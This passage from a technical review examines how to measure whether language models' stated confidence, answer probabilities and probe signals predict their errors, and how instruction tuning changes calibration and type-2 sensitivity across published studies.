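Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, so H(A) is 0.881 bits. It gives high confidence to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and low confidence to 40, of which 16 are right. The remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits for a high-confidence answer, which is right 90% of the time, and 0.971 bits for a low-confidence answer, which is right 40% of the time. The weighted average is 0.670 bits, so knowing the confidence removes 0.212 bits of uncertainty, and the score is 0.212/0.881, or 0.24. The score is 0 if the model gives every answer the same confidence, even if it is perfectly calibrated, and 1 if its confidence separates every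 right answer from every wrong one.

This measure makes no assumption about normal distributions. Servajean and Servajean mention Dayan's *Metacognitive information theory* (2023), a related approach for human observers, as a model-free alternative to meta-d'. But dividing by the entropy doesn't correct for task performance as the M-ratio does. The ideal observers with d' values of 1, 2 and 3 all use their evidence perfectly, yet they score 0.04, 0.13 and 0.24 on a two-level scale with the cut one unit from the midpoint. A model that became more accurate through tuning could therefore score higher without making better use of its evidence.

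The measure has two other weaknesses. It does not distinguish a useful signal from a reversed one, because a model that was always more confident in its wrong answers would also score 1. In a small sample, chance differences between bins also raise the score. With eight bins and 100 answers, a useless signal scores about 0.05 bits on average, and this excess is inversely proportional to the number of answers.

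### The scoring error

All of these measures depend on knowing which answers are right. Cacioli's original scorer accepted an answer if it exactly matched a listed form or had a text similarity of at least 0.85 to one. A scorer like this can reject a right answer for its wording. For example, "George Washington" and "Washington" score only 0.74 on Cacioli's similarity scale. In the revision, Cacioli reported that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

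When the scorer misses right answers, it counts them as errors, which distorts measured type-2 sensitivity. Take two hypothetical models that each get 700 of 1,000 questions right and have a true AUROC2 of 0.80. If the scorer misses a random 53% of the first model's right answers, the apparent errors include 371 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and the measured AUROC2 falls to 0.63. If it misses a random 26% of the second model's right answers, the measured AUROC2 is 0.69, so the models appear to differ even though their true AUROC2 is the same. Missed answers can also inflate AUROC2. If the scorer mostly misses wordy answers with low log-probabilities, low confidence will seem to predict errors when it actually predicts wordiness.

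Scoring errors this large and uneven invalidate the first version's comparisons between models, including the ranking by AUROC2 and the claim that Mistral had the best evidence about its own errors. The findings about efficiency, subjects and temperature had already lost their support because they relied on the M-ratio, as did the finding that the tuned Llama-3 had a slightly lower M-ratio than its base version. This kind of scoring error is especially dangerous when comparing a model before and after tuning, because tuning changes how a model words its answers.

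### M-ratio and numerical format

A second study raises another doubt about M-ratios from open-ended questions. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions in two numerical formats. One format stored the model's weights as 16-bit numbers. The other, Q5_K_M, quantised them, which means it compressed them to roughly five bits each so that the model could run on cheaper hardware.

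| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC2, compressed | AUROC2, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Arts went from the worst subject to the best by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two formats (the published values give −0.20), while AUROC2 ranked the subjects identically in both. Cacioli attributes the new M-ratio ranking to dividing by d', which the format change lowered by 37% in arts and raised by 26% in science.

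But the analysis again used correctness as the stimulus, so the M-ratios should have been close to 1 in both formats. All eight d' values were below 0.9, so small errors in meta-d' change the ratio a lot. The choice of questions may matter as much as the format. Science had this model's lowest M-ratio (0.79) in Cacioli's first study and its highest among the compressed results here, with the same compression but different questions. The perfect agreement in AUROC2 is also partly luck, because history and geography differ by only 0.004 in the 16-bit results. Still, no AUROC2 value changed by more than 0.04, while one M-ratio changed by 0.94. Researchers who compare a base model with its tuned version should run both in the same format.

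### Two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean used tasks that suit meta-d'. They gave three tuned models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, one sentence at a time. The three tasks were to say whether the sentence was positive or negative in tone, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed from it. The model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each sentence belongs to one of two categories and the model has to name one, so d' measures task performance and comes from the answers alone.

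| Task | Model | d' | meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Tone | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Tone | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
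| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The M-ratio was clearly below 1 in all nine cases. GPT-5's M-ratio hardly changed across tasks, while its AUROC2 varied with d', from 0.73 to 0.87. Across all nine cases, the rank correlation between AUROC2 and d' was 0.9. The two measures can also rank models differently. Mistral's M-ratio on speech and writing (0.77) was higher than DeepSeek's on tone (0.69), but DeepSeek's AUROC2 was higher by 0.14 because the tone task was easier for it.

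Coarse ratings probably lowered AUROC2 as well, and they affect meta-d' less. DeepSeek's meta-d' on the missing-"the" task is 0.89, well above zero, but its AUROC2 is only 0.57. Estimating meta-d' from such ratings still takes many trials. Mistral's M-ratio on this task had a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.81 after 10,000 sentences. The tone task was so easy that Servajean and Servajean used 20,000 sentences to get enough errors.

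Smaller two-choice studies can produce too few errors to estimate meta-d' reliably. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano decide whether invented patient descriptions pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to depression. The model was correct on 93.5% of the 108 scored trials, and five of its seven errors fell in a single group of nine trials. Nazzal reported an AUROC2 of 0.876 but treated meta-d' as exploratory.

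Servajean and Servajean tested only finished, tuned models and measured no signal other than stated confidence. Their M-ratios therefore show a shortfall in stated confidence, but not whether tuning caused it.

### Designing a full test

A full test would start with a base model and its tuned versions, preferably one for each stage of post-training. Public releases make this possible. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the same measurements to four checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-7B: the base model and the versions after supervised tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

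The items should be two-choice questions that every checkpoint answers. A researcher can make them from an ordinary multiple-choice test by pairing each right option with one wrong option, and Liu and colleagues describe one project that converted questions to two choices for this purpose. S1 would then mean that option A is right and S2 that option B is right, with each correct half the time. Showing both options has an advantage over asking whether a single statement is true, because psychologists consider equal variance more plausible for choices between two alternatives, as Servajean and Servajean explain. The answer is also a letter, so nobody needs to judge its wording. For the analysis, the software in Ranjan's *metasignal* (2026) computes all 17 measures from Rahnev's comparison and accepts only two-choice tasks.

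Each checkpoint should get the same instructions and worked examples. Because the chat template can affect confidence, the researcher should test tuned models both with and without it and report the results separately. The model's answer should be collected before its confidence, because changes in the prompt may alter both if the model gives them in one reply. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure that avoids this problem. It takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asks how likely that answer is to be correct and allows only a number as the reply. Every base and tuned model tested gave a usable number.

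Tuning often changes accuracy too. In the OLMo comparison, failures on a recall task fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after supervised tuning. To account for this, the researcher can sort the questions into difficulty bands beforehand and compare checkpoints at similar d', or divide each meta-d' by the checkpoint's own d'. Discarding questions according to whether a model got them right would not be a sound way to match accuracy, because the test measures how well confidence predicts correctness. Difficulty bands would also reduce the inflation of the M-ratio that comes from mixing easy and hard questions. Each band should have a d' above 1 and still have enough errors to analyse.

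To measure the internal signal, the researcher should train a new probe on each checkpoint to predict whether that checkpoint's answer is right, using the same number of training questions and reading the activations at the same token each time. The researcher should choose the layer using a separate set of questions and compute the final scores on a third set. The probe should also be compared with a classifier that uses only the words of the question. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen2.5 models to predict whether repeated answers to a question would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a simple classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. A probe that does no better than such a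 classifier may have learned which topics are hard rather than how the model registers its own errors.

The three signals also need matching confidence bins. A probe score can take any value from 0 to 1, while stated confidence may take only three values. Since ties lower AUROC2, a probe could beat stated confidence merely because its scale is finer. To prevent this, the researcher can bin the probe scores and answer probabilities so that each bin holds the same share of answers as the matching level of stated confidence. For example, if a model states 95% for 80% of its answers, the top probe bin should also hold 80% of the answers. The researcher should also report results on the original scales, because errors are harder for a user to find when a model gives nearly every answer the same number.

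### Measuring the separation

Let S be the type-2 sensitivity of a signal. The gap within one checkpoint is the probe's sensitivity minus that of stated confidence. The separation due to tuning is the change in this gap from base model to tuned model:

$$\Delta = \bigl(S_{\text{probe}}^{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{stated}}^{\text{tuned}}\bigr) - \bigl(S_{\text{probe}}^{\text{base}} - S_{\text{stated}}^{\text{base}}\bigr).$$

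A positive value means the signals have moved apart. If d' is the same in both checkpoints, S can be meta-d'. Otherwise it should be the M-ratio. Suppose the probe has an M-ratio of 1 and stated confidence has an M-ratio of 0.5, both before and after tuning. If d' rises from 1 to 2, the gap in meta-d' grows from 0.5 to 1, although neither signal has become more or less efficient. The gap in M-ratio stays at 0.5, so the separation measured with M-ratios is 0.

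The next table illustrates the four hypotheses about tuning with meta-d' values for a model whose d' is 1.5 both before and after tuning. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Hypothesis | Probe score | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Gap | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning hides an intact signal | 1.4 → 1.4 | 1.3 → 1.2 | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.5 → 1.1 | +0.6 |
| Tuning damages the signal | 1.4 → 0.9 | 1.3 → 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 |
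| The signal never reached the report | 1.4 → 1.4 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 0 |
| Tuning improves the report | 1.4 → 1.4 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 0.3 → 1.0 | 1.1 → 0.4 | −0.7 |

We cannot identify the right hypothesis from the separation alone. It is 0 both when tuning damages the signal and when the signal never reached the report, so we need the separate values to distinguish these cases. A positive separation could also come from the probe score rising while the stated-confidence score stays the same, in which case tuning has hidden nothing. A negative separation could come from damage. For example, if the probe score falls from 1.4 to 0.9 and the stated-confidence score, already poor, falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the separation is −0.4 although neither score has improved.

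Dividing one sensitivity by the other can lead to a different conclusion than subtracting them. In the damage example, stated confidence falls from 64% of the probe's sensitivity to 44%, even though the difference stays at 0.5. The difference is better for measuring how much information fails to reach the report, and the ratio is better for measuring the share that gets through. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a ratio, by analogy with the M-ratio, in experiments where researchers alter a model's activations and ask it to report the change. It divides the information in the model's report by the information that a probe recovers. This ratio becomes unreliable when the probe finds little, and the study drops such cases from its main analysis. Choosing the main measure before seeing the data would prevent a researcher from picking whichever gave the more striking result.

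The test would need thousands of questions. With 10,000 sentences in the speech-or-writing task, Servajean and Servajean's 95% intervals for meta-d' extended 0.12 to 0.15 on either side of the estimate. The separation combines four such estimates. If their errors were independent, its interval would extend about 0.24 to 0.31 on either side, which is narrow enough to detect the invented effect of 0.6. With 1,000 questions it would extend 0.75 to 0.97, which is too wide. Because all the signals share the same questions, the researcher can resample whole questions and recompute the four estimates together, which may narrow the interval somewhat.

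### Published studies that come close

No study published by early December 2026 appears to meet all these conditions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* and *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compare base models with tuned ones, but their two signals are answer probability and stated confidence. The OLMo study uses probes at every stage of tuning, but they detect information given earlier in the prompt, not whether the model's answer is wrong.

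*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured all three signals on the same 1,000 held-out TriviaQA questions. For the tuned model Gemma 3 4B, AUROC2 was 0.81 for a last-layer probe, 0.70 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token, and 0.55 for stated confidence. The gap between the probe and stated confidence was about 0.25, but without the same measurements on the base model, we can't tell whether tuning widened it. The model gave almost every answer the same high confidence, and Cacioli left meta-d' for a later study with more varied ratings.

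Ghosh and colleagues planned the study closest to a full test. They preregistered a comparison of Qwen2.5-7B with its instruction-tuned version, using stated confidence, probes and the agreement among ten sampled answers. On a five-label scale, however, the base model used almost only "certain" and "no idea". The preregistered rules required at least three different values, so Ghosh and colleagues had to exclude the base model's stated confidence on all six question sets and could not run the comparison. Even without that problem, the study would have fallen short of a full test, because the probes predicted disagreement between answers rather than errors and the questions were open-ended. In a two-choice version, two labels would be enough to estimate meta-d', as long as the base model used each label often enough and the researcher also grouped the tuned model's ratings into two bins.

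## Answer probabilities before and after tuning

Answer probability is the easiest of the three signals to compare before and after tuning, because a base model assigns probabilities to its answers even if it can't state its confidence as a sensible number. Most published comparisons use it, but they usually measure calibration and rarely measure type-2 sensitivity.

These comparisons cannot test the readout-failure hypothesis on their own because they don't measure hidden activations or stated confidence. Even if answer probability predicts errors less well after tuning, a probe might still find information about those errors in the hidden layers.

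### Semantic calibration

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses sampling to measure confidence on open-ended questions, where a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. The researchers drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, mostly using a second language model. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of 50 responses mean "Paris", semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, the most common answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

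The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a few words or a sentence. Many tuned models were overconfident.

Nobody trains base models for semantic calibration, so it needs an explanation. The one proposed starts from the training loss. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions, but its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. If the model moved ten percentage points of probability from that answer to the others, its average loss on the reference answers would fall by

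$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how often its responses will express each possible meaning. It usually can when it answers directly, but not when it must first work through a mathematics problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were in fact poorly calibrated on mathematics. They were underconfident because their most common answer was usually right but often only slightly more common than the alternatives.

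This explanation requires a proper loss, which preference training does not use. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where π is the model's probability for a response, π_ref is its probability before DPO, and β is a constant. For any one pair, the loss keeps falling as the bracket grows, so training can push the two probabilities ever further apart. No term penalises a model for giving an answer more probability than its chance of being right. DPO and reinforcement learning need not harm calibration, but nothing in their objectives protects it.

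In Mistral-7B, the DPO version was less well calibrated than the base and supervised versions, which fits this account. But DPO training also used new data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

### Supervised tuning can also harm calibration

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on a public instruction dataset using only supervised training, and calibration on MMLU got worse. This is consistent with the proper-loss argument, which covers only questions that resemble the training data, because MMLU questions differ from ordinary instructions. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, which weakens a theoretical limit on its calibration error for unfamiliar data. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target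 probability from the reference token to all the others, reduced the decline in calibration with almost no effect on accuracy. It helped less in the smaller Llama 3 models.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found harm from supervised tuning in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They trained LLaMA-7B on instructions for three passes through the data, and calibration generally got worse with more training. The harm was greater with instructions and responses generated by a GPT model than with human-written ones, which were more varied. It was smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. RLHF caused no clear further harm, but they used LoRA for that stage too, so the result may understate the effect of RLHF that updates all the weights. OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4, published the same year, show only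 the combined effect of all its post-training stages.

Tuning does not always harm calibration either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight base models with their tuned versions on 500 requests that the models had to sort by purpose. ECE rose in five pairs and fell in three, roughly halving in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports mixed results too, for supervised training on individual tasks. Between the first and last pass through the data, calibration worsened in 110 of 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, and only two of those changes were statistically significant.

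### Six model pairs and the chat template

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* uses MMLU to separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the chat template. The researchers gave the base model and the tuned model the same plain prompt, then tested the tuned model again with its chat template. The table gives accuracy for the plain prompt.

| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template |
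|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 70% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 82% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 57% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the template added another 0.027. These effects varied widely between models. The template added slightly more than tuning did in Llama 3.1 70B, but almost nothing in Qwen3 4B. The two prompts also differ slightly in wording, which may account for part of the template's effect.

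The template may raise confidence by presenting an answer as the model's own. To test this, the researchers placed identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and measured P(True). P(True) averaged 15.8 percentage points higher in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 0.098 higher.

The researchers describe the ECE in their MMLU comparison as covering the probabilities of all four options, but the published values look like those for the chosen answer alone. A model with 58% accuracy that always gives one option a probability of 100% has an ECE of 0.42 for the chosen answers and only 0.21 over all the options. Gemma 3 4B has an accuracy of 58% inside the template and an ECE of 0.42. Its probabilities therefore seem saturated, with nearly every chosen answer close to 1. The study doesn't report AUROC2, so it doesn't show whether the small remaining differences in probability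 still separate right answers from wrong ones.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) raises the same question. In models descended from Mistral and Llama 3.1, answer probabilities became more extreme at each stage of post-training, and the number of confident errors grew up to 13.7-fold. This count rises whenever a model's probabilities increase, even if their ranking stays the same.

### How ranking can survive a loss of calibration

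In a two-choice task, a model's confidence p in its chosen option corresponds to log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a base model is perfectly calibrated and tuning triples the log-odds on every question:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = 3\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The table follows four equally large groups of questions.

| Accuracy and original confidence | Log-odds | Tripled log-odds | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
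| 0.62 | 0.49 | 1.47 | 0.813 |
| 0.73 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 0.952 |
| 0.88 | 1.99 | 5.98 | 0.997 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 8.83 | 0.9999 |

The model's answers have not changed, so its accuracy in each group is the same. ECE rises from 0 to 0.15, but AUROC2 stays at 0.72 because the groups are still in the same order by confidence. Dividing the new log-odds by 3 recovers the original confidence exactly. The temperature correction that Kadavath and colleagues tried on their RLHF models works the same way.

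Rounding can erase part of the ranking. Rounding the new values to two decimal places gives the last two groups the same confidence, 1.00, and AUROC2 falls slightly, to 0.71. Rounding them to the nearest 10% ties the top three groups, and AUROC2 falls to 0.63.

With more than two options, the order of questions by confidence can change even without rounding. Suppose a model gives the four options of question A probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of question B 0.45, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18. Its confidence is higher on A. Tripling the differences between the log-probabilities raises its confidence to 0.53 on A, where the top two options have similar probabilities, and to 0.83 on B, which makes its confidence higher on B.

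How researchers treat tokens other than the options can also change the ranking. An option's raw probability falls when the model gives some probability to other tokens, such as those that begin a pleasantry. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared raw probabilities with probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over the permitted answers. For Gemma-3-4B, average AUROC2 over seven tasks was 0.54 with the raw values and 0.75 with the rescaled ones. A comparison between a base model and its tuned version should handle these tokens the same way for both.

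Real tuning also does more than rescale. Rescaling never changes which option is most probable, so it cannot change accuracy, but accuracy rose in all six MMLU pairs. It rose by 6 points in Llama 3.1 8B, so tuning must have changed at least 6% of that model's answers. The old ranking may not apply to the new answers, and tuning may also stretch the log-odds more on some questions than on others. The argument shows that ranking can survive a large rise in ECE, but researchers still have to measure whether it does.

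### Type-2 sensitivity in Llama-3-8B

Few studies directly measure ranking before and after tuning, and terminology makes them harder to find. For example, *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" for a quantity measured with AUROC. Cacioli makes a matched comparison of Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version, using average log-probability as the confidence signal. The table gives the results after the scoring correction. "Metacognitive information" is Cacioli's name for the normalised information measure that replaced the M-ratio.

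| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 47.8% | 58.4% |
| AUROC2, TriviaQA | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| Metacognitive information, TriviaQA (95% interval) | 0.300 (0.282–0.322) | 0.263 (0.244–0.284) |
| Metacognitive information, Natural Questions | 0.145 | 0.157 |
| Slope of the z-ROC, TriviaQA | 1.182 | 0.905 |
| Slope of the z-ROC, Natural Questions | 1.297 | 0.936 |

The base model's answer probabilities are slightly more informative about errors on TriviaQA, while the tuned model's are slightly more informative on Natural Questions. The practical difference is also small. Keeping only the more confident half of the TriviaQA answers raises accuracy by 26 points for the base model and 24 points for the tuned one.

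If the two TriviaQA estimates were independent, the 95% interval for their difference of 0.037 would run from about 0.009 to 0.065, which excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap slightly. Scoring errors are a bigger concern than chance. The correction widened the difference from 0.016 to 0.037, and the corrected scorer still makes mistakes. In a check on seven models, people judged 18.4% of the answers it had rejected to be right, and this share varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

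The comparison also depends on temperature, which is 1 for the values in the table. Between 0.3 and 1, the tuned model's metacognitive information varied by 0.016, while the base model's varied by 0.103 and increased with temperature. The base model's value at 0.3 was therefore probably about 0.20, well below the tuned model's. In open-ended answering, a higher temperature also changes the answers themselves, which is another reason rescaling may not preserve a ranking.

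The change after tuning also varied by subject. Metacognitive information was lower in the tuned model for four of the six TriviaQA subjects, and the largest drop was in science and technology, from 0.256 to 0.140. It was higher for popular culture and sports, rising from 0.269 to 0.350 for sports.

### A change in the shape of the ROC

Tuning had a clearer effect on the shape of the type-2 ROC curve. Converting HR2 and FAR2 to z values and plotting HR2 against FAR2 gives the z-ROC, which is a straight line if confidence is normally distributed. Its slope is the standard deviation of confidence among wrong answers divided by that among right answers. The base model's slope was above 1 because its confidence varied more among wrong answers. After tuning, confidence varied more among right answers, and the slope fell on both question sets.

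Based on the fitted lines for TriviaQA, a strict cutoff that lets through 5% of errors would keep about 37% of the base model's right answers and 42% of the tuned model's. A loose cutoff that lets through half of the errors would keep about 95% of the base model's right answers and 90% of the tuned model's. The tuned model's probabilities are therefore better for selecting a small set of reliable answers, while the base model's are better for discarding the worst ones. AUROC2 does not show this difference because it averages over all cutoffs.

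An earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), also found a lower slope after tuning (0.63, compared with 0.78 before). Its values are unreliable because it used the flawed scorer, which missed 30% of right answers in a human check. Cacioli concluded that tuning mainly makes a model more confident overall and hardly affects how well its confidence identifies errors. The corrected AUROC2 values are compatible with this, but the slope would not have changed if tuning had only raised overall confidence.

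### Evidence from models that are already tuned

Answer probabilities in tuned models often remain useful for identifying errors despite poor calibration. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets with two prompts each. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. For the ten most accurate models, answer probability identified errors better than chance in 99 of 100 tests. GPT-4 Turbo reached an average AUROC2 of 0.86, while the weakest model, Falcon 7B, reached 0.52.

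Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results show that much of this information is present after tuning, but they tested no base models, so tuning could have removed some of it. The more accurate models also had higher AUROC2, with a correlation of 0.83. This is partly expected, because AUROC2 rises with task performance even in an ideal observer. Calibration error was not significantly related to accuracy.

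The kind of tuning may matter more than tuning itself. Xie and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on the same data from seven tasks. They used supervised training for one copy, DPO for another, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, for the third.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
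| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO improved calibration (lower ECE) but worsened ranking (lower AUROC2). Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which brought accuracy closer to the model's high confidence. The fall in AUROC2 came almost entirely from grade-school mathematics, where it dropped from 0.77 to 0.63. The DPO model got 94% of those problems right, so the 0.63 estimate is based on relatively few errors.

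Supervised training improved both measures. Unlike ordinary instruction tuning, it used data from the same seven tasks as the test, and some examples were questions about whether the model's own answer was correct. Those questions cannot explain the whole gain, because average AUROC2 also rose from 0.79 to 0.86 on the four classification tasks, where confidence came directly from the probabilities of the answer options.

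The starting model also shows that saturation can make confidence less useful even when it ranks answers well, as it did on TriviaQA (AUROC2 of 0.83). Xie and colleagues let the model consult retrieved documents whenever its confidence fell below a cutoff. Few answers had intermediate confidence, so raising the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions on which it consulted them only from 25% to 31%. After supervised training, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

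In models that reason before answering, the effect of training also depends on when researchers measure confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model. Models trained with reinforcement learning had poorly calibrated confidence before they began reasoning. Distilled models had fairly informative confidence at that point, but in their finished solutions, confidence tended to be higher when the solution was wrong, and filtering solutions by confidence made the final answers worse. Rescaling the log-odds by a positive factor could not correct this reversed ranking.

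## Stated confidence before and after tuning

If tuning hides an intact error signal, a model's stated confidence should become worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (lower type-2 sensitivity). Researchers often assume that tuning makes stated confidence less reliable. Miao and Ungar base one experiment on the observation that tuned models are more overconfident than base models, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that post-training may strengthen a tendency towards high confidence ratings. Two studies from August 2026 compared stated confidence in matched base and tuned models. Their calibration results conflict, and neither reports type-2 sensitivity.

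### Thirty models with different prompts

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* covers 16 base models and 14 of their tuned versions, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10 in the same reply. The average expected calibration error (ECE) of these ratings was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for tuned ones.

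The researchers also measured how closely the ratings followed answer probability. Across the questions in a single task, the correlation was weak for both kinds of model, averaging 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for tuned ones. Tuning did not weaken the correlation, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

A pooled analysis seems to show the opposite. For each combination of task, model and prompt, the researchers averaged both signals over all the questions, then correlated the averages. The correlation was 0.26 for base models and −0.005 for tuned ones.

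The two analyses can differ because averaging over a task removes the variation between its questions. Suppose a model answers three questions in each of two tasks. In the first task, its answer probabilities are 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00 and its ratings are 8, 9 and 10. In the second, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and the ratings are 7, 8 and 9. Within each task, the correlation between probability and rating is 1. But the averages are 0.90 and 9 for the first task and 0.95 and 8 for the second, so the correlation across tasks is −1. In tuned models, both signals cluster near the top of their scales, so the task averages vary little and a correlation between them is hard to detect. The per-question result matters more for finding errors, because a user has to decide whether to trust individual answers.

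In a regression that controlled for the mean and spread of both signals, tuning had no significant effect on the link between them. But tuning may affect that link by changing those means and spreads, so the regression doesn't rule out an effect.

The study also compared the ratings with how closely five sampled answers agreed in meaning on two open-ended tasks. On each task, the correlation was higher in the tuned model for 9 of the 10 Llama and Mistral pairs. On TriviaQA, it rose from 0.03 to 0.55 in Mistral-7B-v0.3. But the prompts contained example ratings the researchers had chosen at random, so a base model that continued the pattern would write random ratings too.

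### Three pairs with the same prompt

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* asked the base and tuned versions of three models to state the probability that their chosen option was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. All of them received the same request, with no worked examples. The tests were ARC-Easy (grade-school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The arrows in the table run from base to tuned model.

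| Model | Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 49.6% → 60.4% | 0.353 → 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 27.4% → 39.0% | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 76.6% → 93.8% | 0.108 → 0.119 |
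| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 59.6% → 59.7% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.166 → 0.237 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.240 → 0.159 |

Stated confidence rose after tuning in all nine comparisons, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell in six of them. Average ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.25, whereas in the thirty-model study, ECE was higher after tuning.

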